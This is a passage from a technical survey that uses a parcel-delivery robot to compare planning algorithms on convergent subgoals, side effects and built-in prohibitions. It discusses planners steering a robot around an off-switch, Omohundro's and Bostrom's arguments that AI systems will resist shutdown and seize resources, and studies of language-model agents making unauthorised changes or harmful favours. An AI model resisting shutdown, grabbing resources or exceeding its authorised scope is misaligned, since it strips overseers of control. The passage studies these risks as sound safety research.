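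Suppose the robot might get other jobs in the lab, such as watering a plant or switching off a machine. It starts outside, so it has to use an action that adds at-lab. The only two such actions are cross-gallery and enter-lab, and both require have-key. Have-key is therefore a landmark for every goal that the robot can reach only in the lab, which makes it a convergent subgoal in this environment. A colleague who knows that the robot has a job in the lab, but not which job, can predict that it will take the key.

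The robot also needs the key for most other goals. If a goal describes the final state completely, the 20 reachable states give 20 possible goals. The robot must hold the key at some point to reach 18 of them. The two exceptions are the initial state and the same state with the robot in the corridor.

No published paper appears to connect landmarks with instrumental convergence in this way, but the connection follows from comparing the two definitions. Turner and colleagues come close when they describe bottleneck states as convergently instrumental, citing an earlier method by Menache and colleagues that identifies these states and navigates towards them.

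A landmark that many goals share supports a stronger prediction than a subgoal that is merely useful, because every sound planner must make it true, whatever its architecture. But many convergent subgoals aren't landmarks. If a second key hung on a hook, the robot could use either key, so having a particular one wouldn't be a landmark. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) handles such cases with disjunctive landmarks, which are sets of facts of which at least one must be true at some point in every plan. Having one key or the other would be a disjunctive landmark.

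A landmark also has to be true only once. The robot must hold the key at some point, but the definition doesn't require it to keep the key, and keeping it is what would inconvenience the colleague.

### Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument

The best-known argument about convergent subgoals concerns AI systems far more capable than a parcel robot. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. For example, such systems will tend to improve and protect themselves, acquire resources and prevent changes to their goals. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot should try to stay on because it can't play chess when it is turned off.

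In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states the general claim as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some conditions would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list is similar to Omohundro's and includes cognitive enhancement and better technology. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests a psychological urge. His example is filing a tax return, which is a fairly convergent subgoal for people, though nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

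The parcel robot shows how this works without any urge to survive. Suppose every action also has the precondition robot-on, which is true at the start, and that someone in the corridor switches off any robot that enters. In the model, walk-to-corridor now deletes robot-on. Plan B stops working because the robot can't enter the lab once it is off. Regression reaches the subgoals {at-corridor, have-key, robot-on} but can't regress them over walk-to-corridor, which deletes robot-on. Forward search finds a dead end after walk-to-corridor, and in MCTS every simulation that enters the corridor before the delivery gets no reward. All three therefore send the robot through the gallery, where it avoids being switched off but hits the vase.

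The HTN planner with the two methods from earlier finds no plan, because go-to-lab allows only the corridor. It will avoid the switch only if someone writes a method that does. This is a limited exception to "any design". Omohundro's claim is about much more capable systems, and people who write methods for complicated tasks may include a way round such obstacles without thinking of it as resistance to shutdown.

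Recent critics accept much of this reasoning but question how far it goes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises an analysis by the philosopher Gallow, who considered agents with randomly selected desires. Gallow found that instrumental convergence biases such agents towards certain choices, such as preserving their desires and keeping more options open for later, but guarantees none of them. Turner and colleagues had similarly proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions, though not all.

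*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes three claims: that power is useful, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Most people sometimes pursue money, for example, but few rob banks for it. In planning, every successful plan includes a condition that is a landmark, but if a condition is merely useful, the action costs and the search determine whether the planner pursues it and how far. The parcel robot needs the key once, and a planner that minimises the number of actions won't make the robot collect spares.

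### Heuristics that serve many goals

Convergence may also affect how a planner searches. In *Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes planning a holiday visit to his parents. He books a flight without thinking about how to reach the airport, because he expects that part to be easy. He calls constraints "taut" if they are hard to satisfy and "slack" if they are easy. An efficient search deals with the taut constraints first.

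Whether a constraint is taut often depends more on the environment than on the goal. In a city with trains and taxis, for example, getting around is easy whatever the purpose of the trip. Wentworth also argues that coordination between people tends to be a taut constraint in many kinds of organisation. On this view, heuristics depend mainly on the environment, so a planner can reuse them across many different goals. It can also save its solutions to common subproblems, the most common of which are convergent subgoals.

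This works for some goals in the storeroom. The robot needs at least two actions to get into the lab, whatever its job there, so a planner could store that number and use it for every lab job. That number would be too high for the goal {at-corridor}, which the robot can reach in one action. FF avoids this mistake by working out a new relaxed plan for each goal, so it reuses the estimation method but not the estimates.

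Storing estimates is faster but creates a safety problem. If a stored heuristic favours states in which the robot has the key, it may steer the robot towards the key during jobs that don't need it.

### Do instrumental goals restrain themselves?

Most writing on convergent subgoals treats them as a danger, but Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025) that they could be a source of safety. They imagine someone whose only terminal, or final, goal is to bake a chocolate cake. This person wouldn't mind if the oven melted ten minutes after the cake was done. But the oven mustn't melt while they are out buying cocoa powder, because they still need it to bake the cake.

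The argument then moves to a restaurant where several chefs share the final goal of the restaurant's long-term success. Its steps are roughly these:

1. An agent pursues an instrumental goal only so far as it helps a final goal.
2. The final goal usually depends on other subgoals too, so the agent shouldn't achieve one subgoal in a way that makes the others much harder.
3. A chef doesn't know what future customers will order, so this restraint has to cover many possible subgoals.
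4. Other chefs are working on subgoals of their own, so each chef should also be predictable. For example, a chef who uses some eggs should put the rest where the others will look for them.
5. Many subgoals need the same things, such as clean plates, counter space and money. A chef should keep these available for everyone instead of seizing them.
6. If people with different final goals also need the same few things, an agent that avoids interfering with those things will avoid most interference with other people.

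Wentworth and Lorell suggest taking this further and building an AI system that has only instrumental goals and no final goal. They hope such a system would be corrigible, meaning people could correct it or shut it down without resistance.

Partial-order planning already works much like the second step. In the cake example, a causal link would protect the working oven from the start of the plan until baking. A trip to the shop that melted the oven would threaten this link, so the planner would have to find another way to get the cocoa. After baking, the link ends and nothing protects the oven, as in the story.

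But causal links don't cover the restaurant example, because a link needs an action in the plan that will use the condition, and tomorrow's unknown orders aren't in today's plan. In the parcel problem, links protect the key until the robot enters the lab. No action in plan B needs the key after that, so the links don't require the robot to return it to the desk. They also don't require the robot to tell anyone where it put the key. Finally, a causal link either holds or breaks, while the argument is about making other subgoals "much harder", which is a matter of degree.

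The most serious objection concerns the final two steps. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that, before those steps, the argument covers only subgoals of the same final goal, and that a chef might happily harm a taxi driver in another city. A commenter argued that any two agents who know they share a final goal will want to cooperate, so it matters little that their goals are instrumental. The commenter expected an agent with only convergent goals to turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and saw no reason for it to respect anyone with different final goals.

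The reply was that the convergence sought was mainly in the constraints. If plans for many different final goals contain roughly the same constraints, an agent can respect those constraints without knowing what anyone's final goal is. It would build batteries on a large scale only if this didn't obstruct other subgoals, and it would make the batteries available to others.

This answers the batteries example only if the right constraints recur. Another commenter described a friend playing loud dance music in the woods at night. Their companions thought it harmless because no other people were near, but the commenter worried about the sleeping squirrels and pigeons. A constraint can protect the animals only if someone first decides that their needs count. In another reply, a commenter pointed out that agents have good reason to obstruct each other's subgoals in war and law enforcement.

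Bostrom had warned against relying on instrumental values for safe conduct. He argued that an agent may cooperate with people because this helps it calculate more digits of pi, then turn on them as soon as destroying them would help more. Wentworth and Lorell's proposal tries to avoid this by removing the final goal. But they list the exact definition of an instrumental goal, with all its constraints, as an open problem, so no one could yet give such a goal to a planner.

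### Subgoals that outlive their purpose

Bostrom says that intelligent agents have reason to protect their final goals but will routinely change their subgoals as they learn more. Not every planner changes its subgoals this way. For example, someone might permanently unlock the lab door and update the model so that cross-gallery and enter-lab no longer require have-key.

Regression never adds have-key to its list, because no action needs it. A* finds a two-step plan, cross-gallery and hand-over. In MCTS, fetching the key first now lowers the reward from 0.81 to 0.729, so with enough simulations the search stops choosing take-key. A greedy forward search may still take the key, but only as it may take any other irrelevant action, such as switching on a lamp.

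The HTN planner still makes the robot fetch the key, because deliver-parcel starts with take-key and go-to-lab lists have-key as a precondition. The robot will remove the key from the desk on every delivery until someone rewrites the methods. A learned value function can cause a similar problem in MCTS. If designers trained it while the door was locked, it may overrate states in which the robot has the key, and a short search may not correct the error.

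(All of this assumes that the planner runs again after the change. A robot that follows an old plan will take the key whichever planner produced the plan. Causal links make this easier to prevent, because a program that monitors the plan can check whether a later action still needs the key.)

A subgoal can also do harm while it is still necessary, if the planner pursues it without regard to the final goal. Hoffmann and colleagues speed up planning by giving a planner one set of landmarks at a time. The planner finds a way to reach any one of them, then gets the next set, and receives the full goal only at the end. With the goal {delivered, vase-intact}, the robot would first take the key. The next target would be at-lab, and the shortest route there, through the gallery, breaks the vase. By the time the planner receives the full goal, no plan can achieve it, although plan B would have worked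 from the initial state.

Hoffmann and colleagues knew about such dead ends. They also tried a version in which the planner had to preserve every final goal it had already achieved. This often made the next step impossible, because some problems require the planner to undo a goal and achieve it again later.

Chan and colleagues looked for a compromise in MCTS. Their planner, LAMP, estimates two values for each action, one for the current landmark φ and one for the final goal g, and picks the action with the highest

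α Q_φ(s, a) + (1 − α) Q_g(s, a)

When α is 0, this is ordinary UCT. When α is 1, the planner considers only the landmark. In one of the paper's examples, an action that reaches the landmark quickly has values of 1 for the landmark and 1/8 for the goal, while a better action has 1/2 and 1/4. The planner picks the worse action when α exceeds 1/5.

Landmarks often helped in tests by Chan and colleagues. LAMP did significantly better than UCT on 25 of 29 problems without dead ends. On one of these, a block-stacking problem with 100 simulations per decision, UCT needed 113 actions on average, while LAMP with α at 0.2 needed 42. On another 29 problems, from domains where the planner could get permanently stuck, LAMP did significantly better on only 11.

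One of those problems shows how a subgoal can work against its goal. A car has to cross a triangular road network, with a 50% chance of a flat tyre on every move. The quickest way to the first landmark leads onto an unsafe road, although a safe route to the destination exists. With 5,000 simulations per decision, UCT reached the destination in all 75 runs. LAMP succeeded in 47% of runs with α at 0.2 and in 17% with α at 0.8.

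## Side effects: what counts as one and which planners represent it

The robot takes the key because it needs it to get into the lab, but no later step depends on breaking the vase, and the delivery would succeed either way. Comparing planners therefore requires determining which changes count as side effects and whether the search records them when choosing between plans.

### Changed facts, blocked goals and blocked routines

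Klassen and colleagues define three kinds of side effect, the simplest of which is the fluent side effect. Let I be the initial state, G the goal and δ(I, π) the state after plan π. A fluent f is a fluent side effect of π if it is true in δ(I, π) but is in neither I nor G. If f is true in I and false in δ(I, π), then ¬f ("not f") is a fluent side effect.

| Plan | Became true, outside the goal | Became false | Fluent side effects |
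|---|---|---|---|
| A | at-lab, have-key | at-store, key-on-desk, vase-intact | 5 |
| B | at-lab, have-key | at-store, key-on-desk | 4 |
| C | none | none | 0 |

The number of side effects is a poor measure of harm. Two of plan A's five side effects are just the robot's change of location. Another two are a single event, the key moving from the desk to the robot's hand, which is counted twice because the model has a fluent for each place. The vase counts once, the same as the robot's absence from the storeroom. People can give some fluents more weight, but they have to know in advance which ones matter.

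A plan has a goal side effect if it leaves another agent unable to achieve a goal that the agent could have achieved from the initial state. To check for one here, the model needs an action for the colleague, such as pick-up-key, which has the precondition key-on-desk and adds colleague-has-key. At the start, the colleague can achieve {colleague-has-key} in one step. After plan A or B, the key is no longer on the desk and the colleague has no action that would put it there, so both plans have a goal side effect. After plan C, the colleague can still pick up the key. If the colleague might also want to put flowers in the vase, plan A blocks two goals, plan B one and plan C none.

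Klassen and colleagues give each of these possible goals a weight and score a plan by the total weight of the goals it blocks. If the weights are probabilities, the plan with the lowest score is the one most likely to leave the next agent's goal achievable. People may also give weight to goals that nobody is likely to pursue, to preserve others' freedom to choose them.

A policy side effect blocks one way of achieving a goal, even if another way remains. Suppose the robot hung the key on a hook by the door, where the colleague could also take it. The goal is still achievable, but a colleague who always goes to the desk will not find the key. Any plan that makes a goal impossible also blocks every routine that would have achieved it, so a goal side effect comes with policy side effects.

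All three definitions compare only the states before and after the plan. They don't count the several steps in plan C when the key is away from the desk, because nobody else acts until the robot has finished. A machine that avoids all change might also try to stop people and nature from changing things, but the same assumption removes this well-known difficulty, since only the robot's actions change anything in a classical model.

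### Which searches represent the vase

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) distinguishes observing a side effect from recognising that it is undesirable. A robot may detect that it has scratched a wall but have no information that people dislike scratches. This distinction is useful for comparing planners.

With the goal {delivered}, a regression planner doesn't even represent the damage, because none of its sets of subgoals on the way to plan A contains vase-intact. The last set contains key-on-desk, but only as a condition for taking the key at the start, and the search doesn't track where the key ends up. The delete list of cross-gallery includes vase-intact, but the planner uses that list only to check for conflicts with its current subgoals.

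A programmer could extend the search to keep a list of initial facts that the unfinished plan will destroy. Cross-gallery would put the vase on that list immediately, because no later action repairs it. Standard regression keeps no such list. (Simulating the finished plan from the initial state would also reveal the damage, but by then the search has already made its choice.)

A forward planner has the information needed to detect a side effect throughout its search. After take-key and cross-gallery, the state is {at-lab, have-key}, and comparing it with the initial state shows that the vase is gone. A* never makes this comparison, and the vase affects neither the cost so far nor the estimate of the remaining cost.

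The same is true of MCTS if its simulator tracks the vase. Breaking the vase can change an action's UCT score only if it changes the reward.

HTN planners such as SHOP2 also track the full state, but their protection against side effects comes from the methods. If the only method for go-to-lab uses the corridor, the robot avoids the vase even when the model has no fluent for it, as long as the person who wrote the method knew the vase was there. If vase-intact were deleted from the model, forward search could not detect the damage, but the HTN planner would still return plan C. A method that goes through the gallery breaks the vase however well the model describes it.

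| Planner | Does the search represent the vase when the goal is {delivered}? | What would make it avoid the gallery? |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | No | Vase-intact in the goal, or a higher cost for cross-gallery |
| Forward search | Yes, in every state | The same changes, or a penalty for states with a broken vase |
| MCTS | Yes, if the simulator tracks it | A penalty in the reward |
| HTN planning | Often, in the current state | Methods that use only the corridor |

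So forward search isn't safer than regression when the goal is incomplete. A* and breadth-first regression both return plan A. But a safeguard is easier to add to forward search, because the planner already holds the states that the safeguard would compare.

### Putting the vase in the goal

With the goal {delivered, vase-intact}, every sound planner that works from this goal has to keep the vase intact. The planners differ in how soon they rule out the gallery. Regression does so as soon as it considers cross-gallery, before working out how the robot would get there:

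| Subgoals | Action | New subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| delivered, vase-intact | hand-over | at-lab, vase-intact |
| at-lab, vase-intact | cross-gallery | undefined, because the action deletes vase-intact |
| at-lab, vase-intact | enter-lab | at-corridor, have-key, vase-intact |
| at-corridor, have-key, vase-intact | walk-to-corridor | at-store, have-key, vase-intact |
| at-store, have-key, vase-intact | take-key | at-store, key-on-desk, vase-intact |

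No action adds vase-intact, so it stays in every set until the search reaches the initial state and returns plan B.

Without a heuristic, forward search has to simulate the damage before it finds plan B. With all costs at 1, Dijkstra's algorithm expands at least three states with a broken vase first. A delete-relaxation heuristic avoids this by ruling out every such state. In MCTS, if only a delivery with the vase intact earns a reward, simulations through the gallery earn nothing, and the search gradually shifts to the corridor. An HTN planner that doesn't check goals separately from tasks still accepts a plan from a gallery method, so the new goal has no effect.

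Plan B leaves the colleague without the key, so the longer goal prevents one side effect and permits the other. In STRIPS, an action changes only what its description lists, but there is no matching convention that everything outside the goal should stay as it was. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) compare this problem to the frame problem, which led Nilsson and Fikes to the STRIPS format. In both cases, people need a way to avoid listing everything that shouldn't change.

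Longer lists may not solve this in complicated environments. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a lower bound on how much information about what people really want a safe reward function must contain, and describes conditions under which that amount is prohibitive. People can also state prohibitions separately from the goal, with dont-disturb and restore constraints, but someone still has to think of each thing to protect, such as the vase. Klassen and colleagues instead make the planner minimise side effects by default.

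### Turning side effects into action costs

Their method translates the original problem into another planning problem, whose cheapest plan has the fewest side effects. For fluent side effects the translation has three parts:

- The robot's own actions cost nothing.
- A new action, end, becomes applicable when the original goal holds. After it, the robot can do nothing more.
- For every fluent outside the goal, the planner must then add one of two bookkeeping actions. One requires the fluent to have its initial value and is free. The other requires the value to have changed and costs 1.

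The parcel problem has six fluents outside the goal. After the translation, plan A costs 5, plan B costs 4 and plan C costs 0, so an optimal planner returns plan C. It would never return plan C for the original problem with positive action costs. One drawback is that the robot's actions now cost 0, so adding unnecessary actions doesn't always make a plan more expensive. A version of plan C in which the robot picks up the key and puts it back ten times also costs 0.

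The translation for policy side effects applies regression to the other agent's goal. Regressing {colleague-has-key} over pick-up-key gives {key-on-desk}, the condition the colleague's routine requires. The robot's planner then penalizes any plan that ends in a state where the routine no longer works. Regression can therefore identify the colleague's interests, which it leaves out when a planner applies it to the robot's goal.

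Goal side effects take more work because the planner has to consider every way the other agents might reach their goals. It first finds a plan for the robot and copies the final state. It then tries to achieve each of the other agents' possible goals in turn, starting from that copy, and adds a penalty equal to the goal's weight whenever it fails.

### The 2022 experiments

Klassen and colleagues tested these translations on twelve problems from four domains. They designed one domain themselves, in which a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every map cell it touches. Animals can't enter oily cells, so the oil can keep a beaver from reaching a tree or some wood, or a raccoon from washing its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three cells. They adapted the other three domains, zenotravel, floortile and storage, from standard competition problems.

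| Problem | What the planner minimised | Fluent side effects | Blocked goals | Planning time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wildlife | nothing beyond the usual cost | 17 | 3 | 0.5 |
| wildlife | fluent side effects | 13 | 3 | 20.2 |
| wildlife | blocked goals | not reported | 1 | 38.0 |
| floortile-a | nothing beyond the usual cost | 6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| floortile-a | fluent side effects | 2 | 1 | 16.9 |
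| floortile-a | blocked goals | not reported | 0 | 56.4 |

In the wildlife problem, minimising the number of changed facts made the truck leave less mess, but the animals still couldn't achieve any of their three goals. Minimising the number of blocked goals kept two of the three achievable. In the plan that Klassen and colleagues illustrate, the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon can still reach the fountain, but the raccoon has to take a different route, which is a policy side effect.

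The floortile-a result is more worrying because the planner, in cutting the number of changed facts from six to two, blocked another agent's goal that the standard plan had left open. A count of changed facts doesn't show which facts other agents need. The same thing could happen in the storeroom. If the corridor had three lamps that switched on when the robot passed and stayed on, Plan C would have three fluent side effects. A plan that went through the gallery and still returned the key would have only one, the broken vase, so minimising changed facts would favour the gallery route.

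Minimising change helped in some other problems. The standard plan blocked at least one goal in five of the twelve problems, and the plan with the fewest changed facts blocked none in four of those five. But three of these four are versions of the same storage problem, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated problems would be. Klassen and colleagues also caution that the results depend heavily on the details of each domain.

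Avoiding side effects took at least ten times as long as standard planning in nearly every case, and the translation itself was sometimes slow. When Klassen and colleagues added two irrelevant duplicates of every object to one version of the storage problem, the translation time rose from 0.9 seconds to about 50 seconds.

The study compares objectives, not planner architectures, since every run used Fast Downward, a forward-search planner. The time comparison is also rough, because the runs that minimised blocked goals used Fast Downward's LAMA configuration and the others used its LM-Cut configuration. To test the effect of architecture, someone would have to give the same incomplete goal to several satisficing planners and count the side effects of their plans.

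*Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) gives a clearer example of a planner's design causing side effects. It studies planners that save time by ignoring unlikely outcomes. In its example, a robot on a pavement has a 10% chance of sliding into the street at high speed and a 2% chance at low speed. A planner that ignores sliding has no instructions for a robot in the street, so the robot has to replan while standing in traffic. A planner with the same goal but a full model would have instructions ready. The proposed remedy is to consider every outcome of actions that may lead to risky states, and only the most likely outcome of other actions. In three test domains, this greatly reduced replanning in risky states without slowing the planner down, though people had to specify which states were risky.

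Minimising blocked goals also depends on what people specify. Klassen and colleagues wrote the lists of possible goals by hand, and they warn that a robot protecting the goals on a list may cause more disruption to goals that aren't on it. Their method covers only the next goal after the robot's plan, and it leaves out agents who act at the same time as the robot. It also needs a model detailed enough to represent whether a vase is broken.

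### Earlier penalties in reinforcement learning

Research on side effects began mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. One early approach gave an agent extra reward for staying able to return to its starting state. This fails if the task itself can't be undone. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent making an omelette loses the extra reward once it breaks the eggs, so it loses nothing more by setting the kitchen on fire.

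Krakovna and colleagues proposed rewarding agents for staying able to complete possible future tasks. On its own, this reward gave agents a reason to interfere with other people. In a simulated sushi restaurant, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because some future task might involve the dish. The researchers therefore added a baseline, such as doing nothing, and ignored future tasks that would have become impossible under it. In small grid worlds, the exact version of this method avoided both side effects and interference. A neural-network approximation was less reliable. In the hardest environment, it still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no side-effect penalty.

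*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that such methods protect the agent's own options. In the parcel problem, they protect the vase but not the colleague. The robot can still reach ten states after plan B or plan C, compared with five after plan A. If the baseline is doing nothing, the final states of plans B and C earn the same future-task reward. The robot can always bring the key back, so its own options are no worse in plan B, but the colleague still has no key. Klassen and colleagues make the same point with a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, where shorter agents can't reach it.

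Later work has tried to include other people more directly. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) describes an agent that learns to consider others' wellbeing and their ability to act in future. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a method for learning which effects are undesirable by asking people in several formats.

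Choosing a baseline is still difficult. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Krakovna and colleagues had already shown that this baseline can miss delayed damage. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing it.

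### Learned models and incomplete goals

When people write a planning model by hand, they usually write the goal at the same time, and the two tend to fit together. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, warn that this fit may disappear when a program learns the model from data. They list six situations that lead to incomplete goals, some of which are likelier with a learned model. In the storeroom, they would look like this:

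- The person doesn't realise that the robot could hit the vase. Writing the model by hand might have forced them to think about it.
- The person misunderstands what a learned fluent means, such as how much damage still counts as "intact".
- The model has a fluent for the vase, but the person doesn't know this and so can't use it in the goal.
- The model has no fluent for the vase.
- The model wrongly predicts that the vase survives, and the person relies on this.
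- The person assumes that any sensible robot would avoid the vase without being told.

The same paper also suggests that a general-purpose learned model might contain many fluents, including ones that nobody thought about when setting the goal. An algorithm could then detect side effects that its users hadn't foreseen. But the extra fluents would help only if someone added an objective that covers facts outside the goal. Otherwise, standard regression would ignore them as irrelevant, and A* would keep them in its states without using them.

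Language models now write planning models too. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to turn written descriptions into formal models. For nine simple games, 134 of the 135 results passed a check for internal consistency, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly. An exact match is a strict standard, since two reasonable models can differ in detail. In more open-ended situations, most of the language models tended to leave out expected elements. Side-effect measures use the formal model, so they don't count effects on a person or object missing from it. Djaffal and colleagues didn't test how the errors affect plans.

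Translating a task into a planning language can also omit explicit goals. In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) had language models translate scheduling tasks into PDDL2.1, which extends the STRIPS style to actions with durations. The translations included only 1.06% of the intended goal conditions. Translating the same tasks into a general constraint format led to correct plans 94% of the time, so the choice of language accounts for much of the failure.

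### Language models as planners

Language models can also plan directly, without a separate search program. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* tests how safely they plan when the goal doesn't mention the danger. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models household and other robot tasks in a formal planning language. In one, a robot has to put down a knife with a child nearby. Putting it on the table or in a drawer would achieve the goal, but the drawer is safer. The best planner failed to produce a valid plan on only 0.4% of the tasks, yet about 28% of its plans were dangerous.

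Better planning did little to improve safety awareness. Across 18 open models, the share of valid plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, but the share of all plans that avoided the danger stayed between 38% and 57%. The models also did worse when the safe plan needed more extra steps, a disadvantage plan B shares because it is one step longer than plan A. These models date from 2025 or earlier. Three proprietary models that reason at length before answering did better, at 71% to 81%.

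*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) instead defines a side effect as any change to emails, calendars or support tickets that the user didn't authorise, even if the change does no harm. Plan C has no fluent side effects, but it could still be a violation under this definition if the robot had no permission to touch the key. In the paper's tests, eleven language models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where any change made before asking a clarifying question counted as a violation. Without those requests, the figure for successful runs was 4.1%.

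Unstated constraints are easy to overlook because the task still gets done. When *AM-Bench* (2026) left constraints missing or ambiguous, agents' task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but their compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that coding agents with vague instructions often went beyond the intended scope, in 60% to 77% of cases on shared systems such as those that control deployment and traffic. It recommends the simple precaution of naming the exact resource to change.

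Penalties can work here too, but they can also make agents less helpful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do favours for each other at the expense of an absent team. Penalising harmful favours made the agents safer, partly because they helped each other less. Telling the agents exactly which of their code changes had broken the tests cut the rate of harmful favours from 43.9% to 20.7%, while raising the overall rate of favours from 77.5% to 87%.

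## Building prohibitions into a planner

A planner that penalizes a harmful plan may still choose it if every alternative scores worse, whereas a prohibition rules the plan out regardless of the alternatives. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) proposed a way to build prohibitions into a partial-order planner. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that robots must not injure people or stand by while people come to harm. One of their examples is a robot that fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy road.

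Weld and Etzioni chose constraints that a plan either meets or breaks. They also considered giving the agent a utility function, which scores states by how desirable they are, but in the worst case the planner would have to examine every plan to find the best one. Constraints can express less than a utility function, but they are easier to add to existing planners.

### Dont-disturb and restore

Let s₀ be the initial state, sⱼ the state after the plan's j-th action, and sₙ the final state. For a condition C, the two constraints are:

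- dont-disturb(C): if C is true in s₀, it must be true in every sⱼ
- restore(C): if C is true in s₀, it must be true in sₙ, unless the goal contradicts C

Neither constraint requires the agent to make C true. If someone wants all their files kept private and one file is already readable by others, the agent may leave that file alone and only has to avoid exposing more files. Dont-disturb constraints also never conflict with each other, because doing nothing satisfies all of them.

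They can conflict with the goal, and then the constraint wins: the agent must refuse the order. Restore constraints rank below the goal. Here is how the constraints affect the parcel problem with the goal {delivered}, leaving aside plans with needless steps:

| Constraint | Remaining plans |
|---|---|
| dont-disturb(vase-intact) | B and C |
| dont-disturb(key-on-desk) | none |
| restore(key-on-desk) | C, and a five-step plan that goes through the gallery and returns the key |
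| dont-disturb(vase-intact) and restore(key-on-desk) | C |

Dont-disturb(key-on-desk) rules out every plan because the robot needs the key to get into the lab, and take-key removes the key from the desk. The robot has to refuse the delivery even though it could bring the key back afterwards. Restore(key-on-desk) lets the robot take the key but requires the robot to put it back.

The definition of restore is stricter than its purpose requires. If the robot had no return-key action, every delivery would break the constraint, because the goal {delivered} doesn't contradict key-on-desk. But Weld and Etzioni write that an order should take priority when the agent can't carry it out without leaving a mess, and their algorithm would let the robot deliver the parcel.

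### The violation test

Before the planner adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint. The test returns the condition under which the effect would break the constraint. For example, if the constraint protects "P or Q" and the effect makes P false, the test returns "Q is false". If the test finds a possible violation, the planner has four responses:

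- Disavow: if the effect was already true in the initial state, it does no new damage, and the planner may add the action.
- Confront: if the effect happens only under some condition, the planner adds a subgoal to make that condition false when the action takes place.
- Evade: if the constraint allows an alternative, such as Q in the example above, the planner makes sure that the alternative is true after the action. It uses regression to work out what must hold beforehand.
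- Refuse: otherwise, the planner leaves the action out and looks for another way to reach its subgoal.

Weld and Etzioni illustrate this with a software agent that has to free up disk space. A dont-disturb constraint says that every file must either still exist or have a copy on tape. The agent considers deleting a file called paper.tex, and the test returns "paper.tex is not on tape". The agent can't disavow the effect, because the file existed at the start. It can't confront the effect either, because deletion always removes the file. It must either evade the violation by copying the file to tape first, or refuse to delete it. (Disavowal would work for a temporary file that the agent had created itself.)

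Evasion could also make the key constraint less rigid. Suppose the robot can leave a note on the desk saying where the key is, and the constraint is dont-disturb(key-on-desk or note-on-desk). Taking the key then breaks the constraint only if there is no note. The planner finds by regression that the note must already be there when the robot takes the key, so it adds leave-note before take-key. If crossing the gallery broke the vase only in the dark, the planner could use confrontation and add a subgoal to have the lights on.

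### Threats, costs and cleaning up

The test extends the threat detection that partial-order planners already use. If a fact is true at the start, a dont-disturb constraint on it works like a causal link from the start action to the finish action. Any action that deletes the fact threatens the link, and reordering can't remove the threat. A restore constraint works more like an extra goal, which a later action may also achieve. In the parcel problem, return-key can supply key-on-desk at the end, so the robot may take the key in the meantime.

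Each test is quick, and the time it takes grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. The effect on total planning time is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer options to search, which may speed up planning, but the planner may also have to search much deeper to find a safe plan, and it may never stop if none exists.

The planner handles restore constraints in two phases. It first ignores them and finds a plan that achieves the goal and obeys the dont-disturb constraints. It then checks which effects break a restore constraint and adds a cleanup goal for each. Cleaning up can make a new mess, as when wiping a counter drops crumbs on the floor, so the planner also checks the cleanup actions. It abandons any cleanup goal it can't achieve.

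This method can miss a tidy plan. With restore(vase-intact), the planner might choose the gallery in the first phase. In the second phase, it would add vase-intact as a cleanup goal, find no action that repairs a vase, and fail, although plan B would have kept the vase intact. The planner could reconsider the first phase, but it might then have to search through every way of achieving the goal. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that the method can miss tidy plans, but they report that this didn't happen in the cases they studied, mostly because the actions were easy to reverse. For instance, a software agent that uncompresses a file can compress it again.

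### The same prohibitions in other planners

Forward search can discard any state in which a protected condition no longer holds. With dont-disturb(vase-intact), A* would discard the state after cross-gallery and return plan B.

Forward search has more trouble finding ways to evade a constraint. A partial-order planner derives the leave-note action from the constraint, while a forward planner has to find it by trying actions. A delete-relaxation heuristic doesn't help, because the note isn't part of any goal or precondition.

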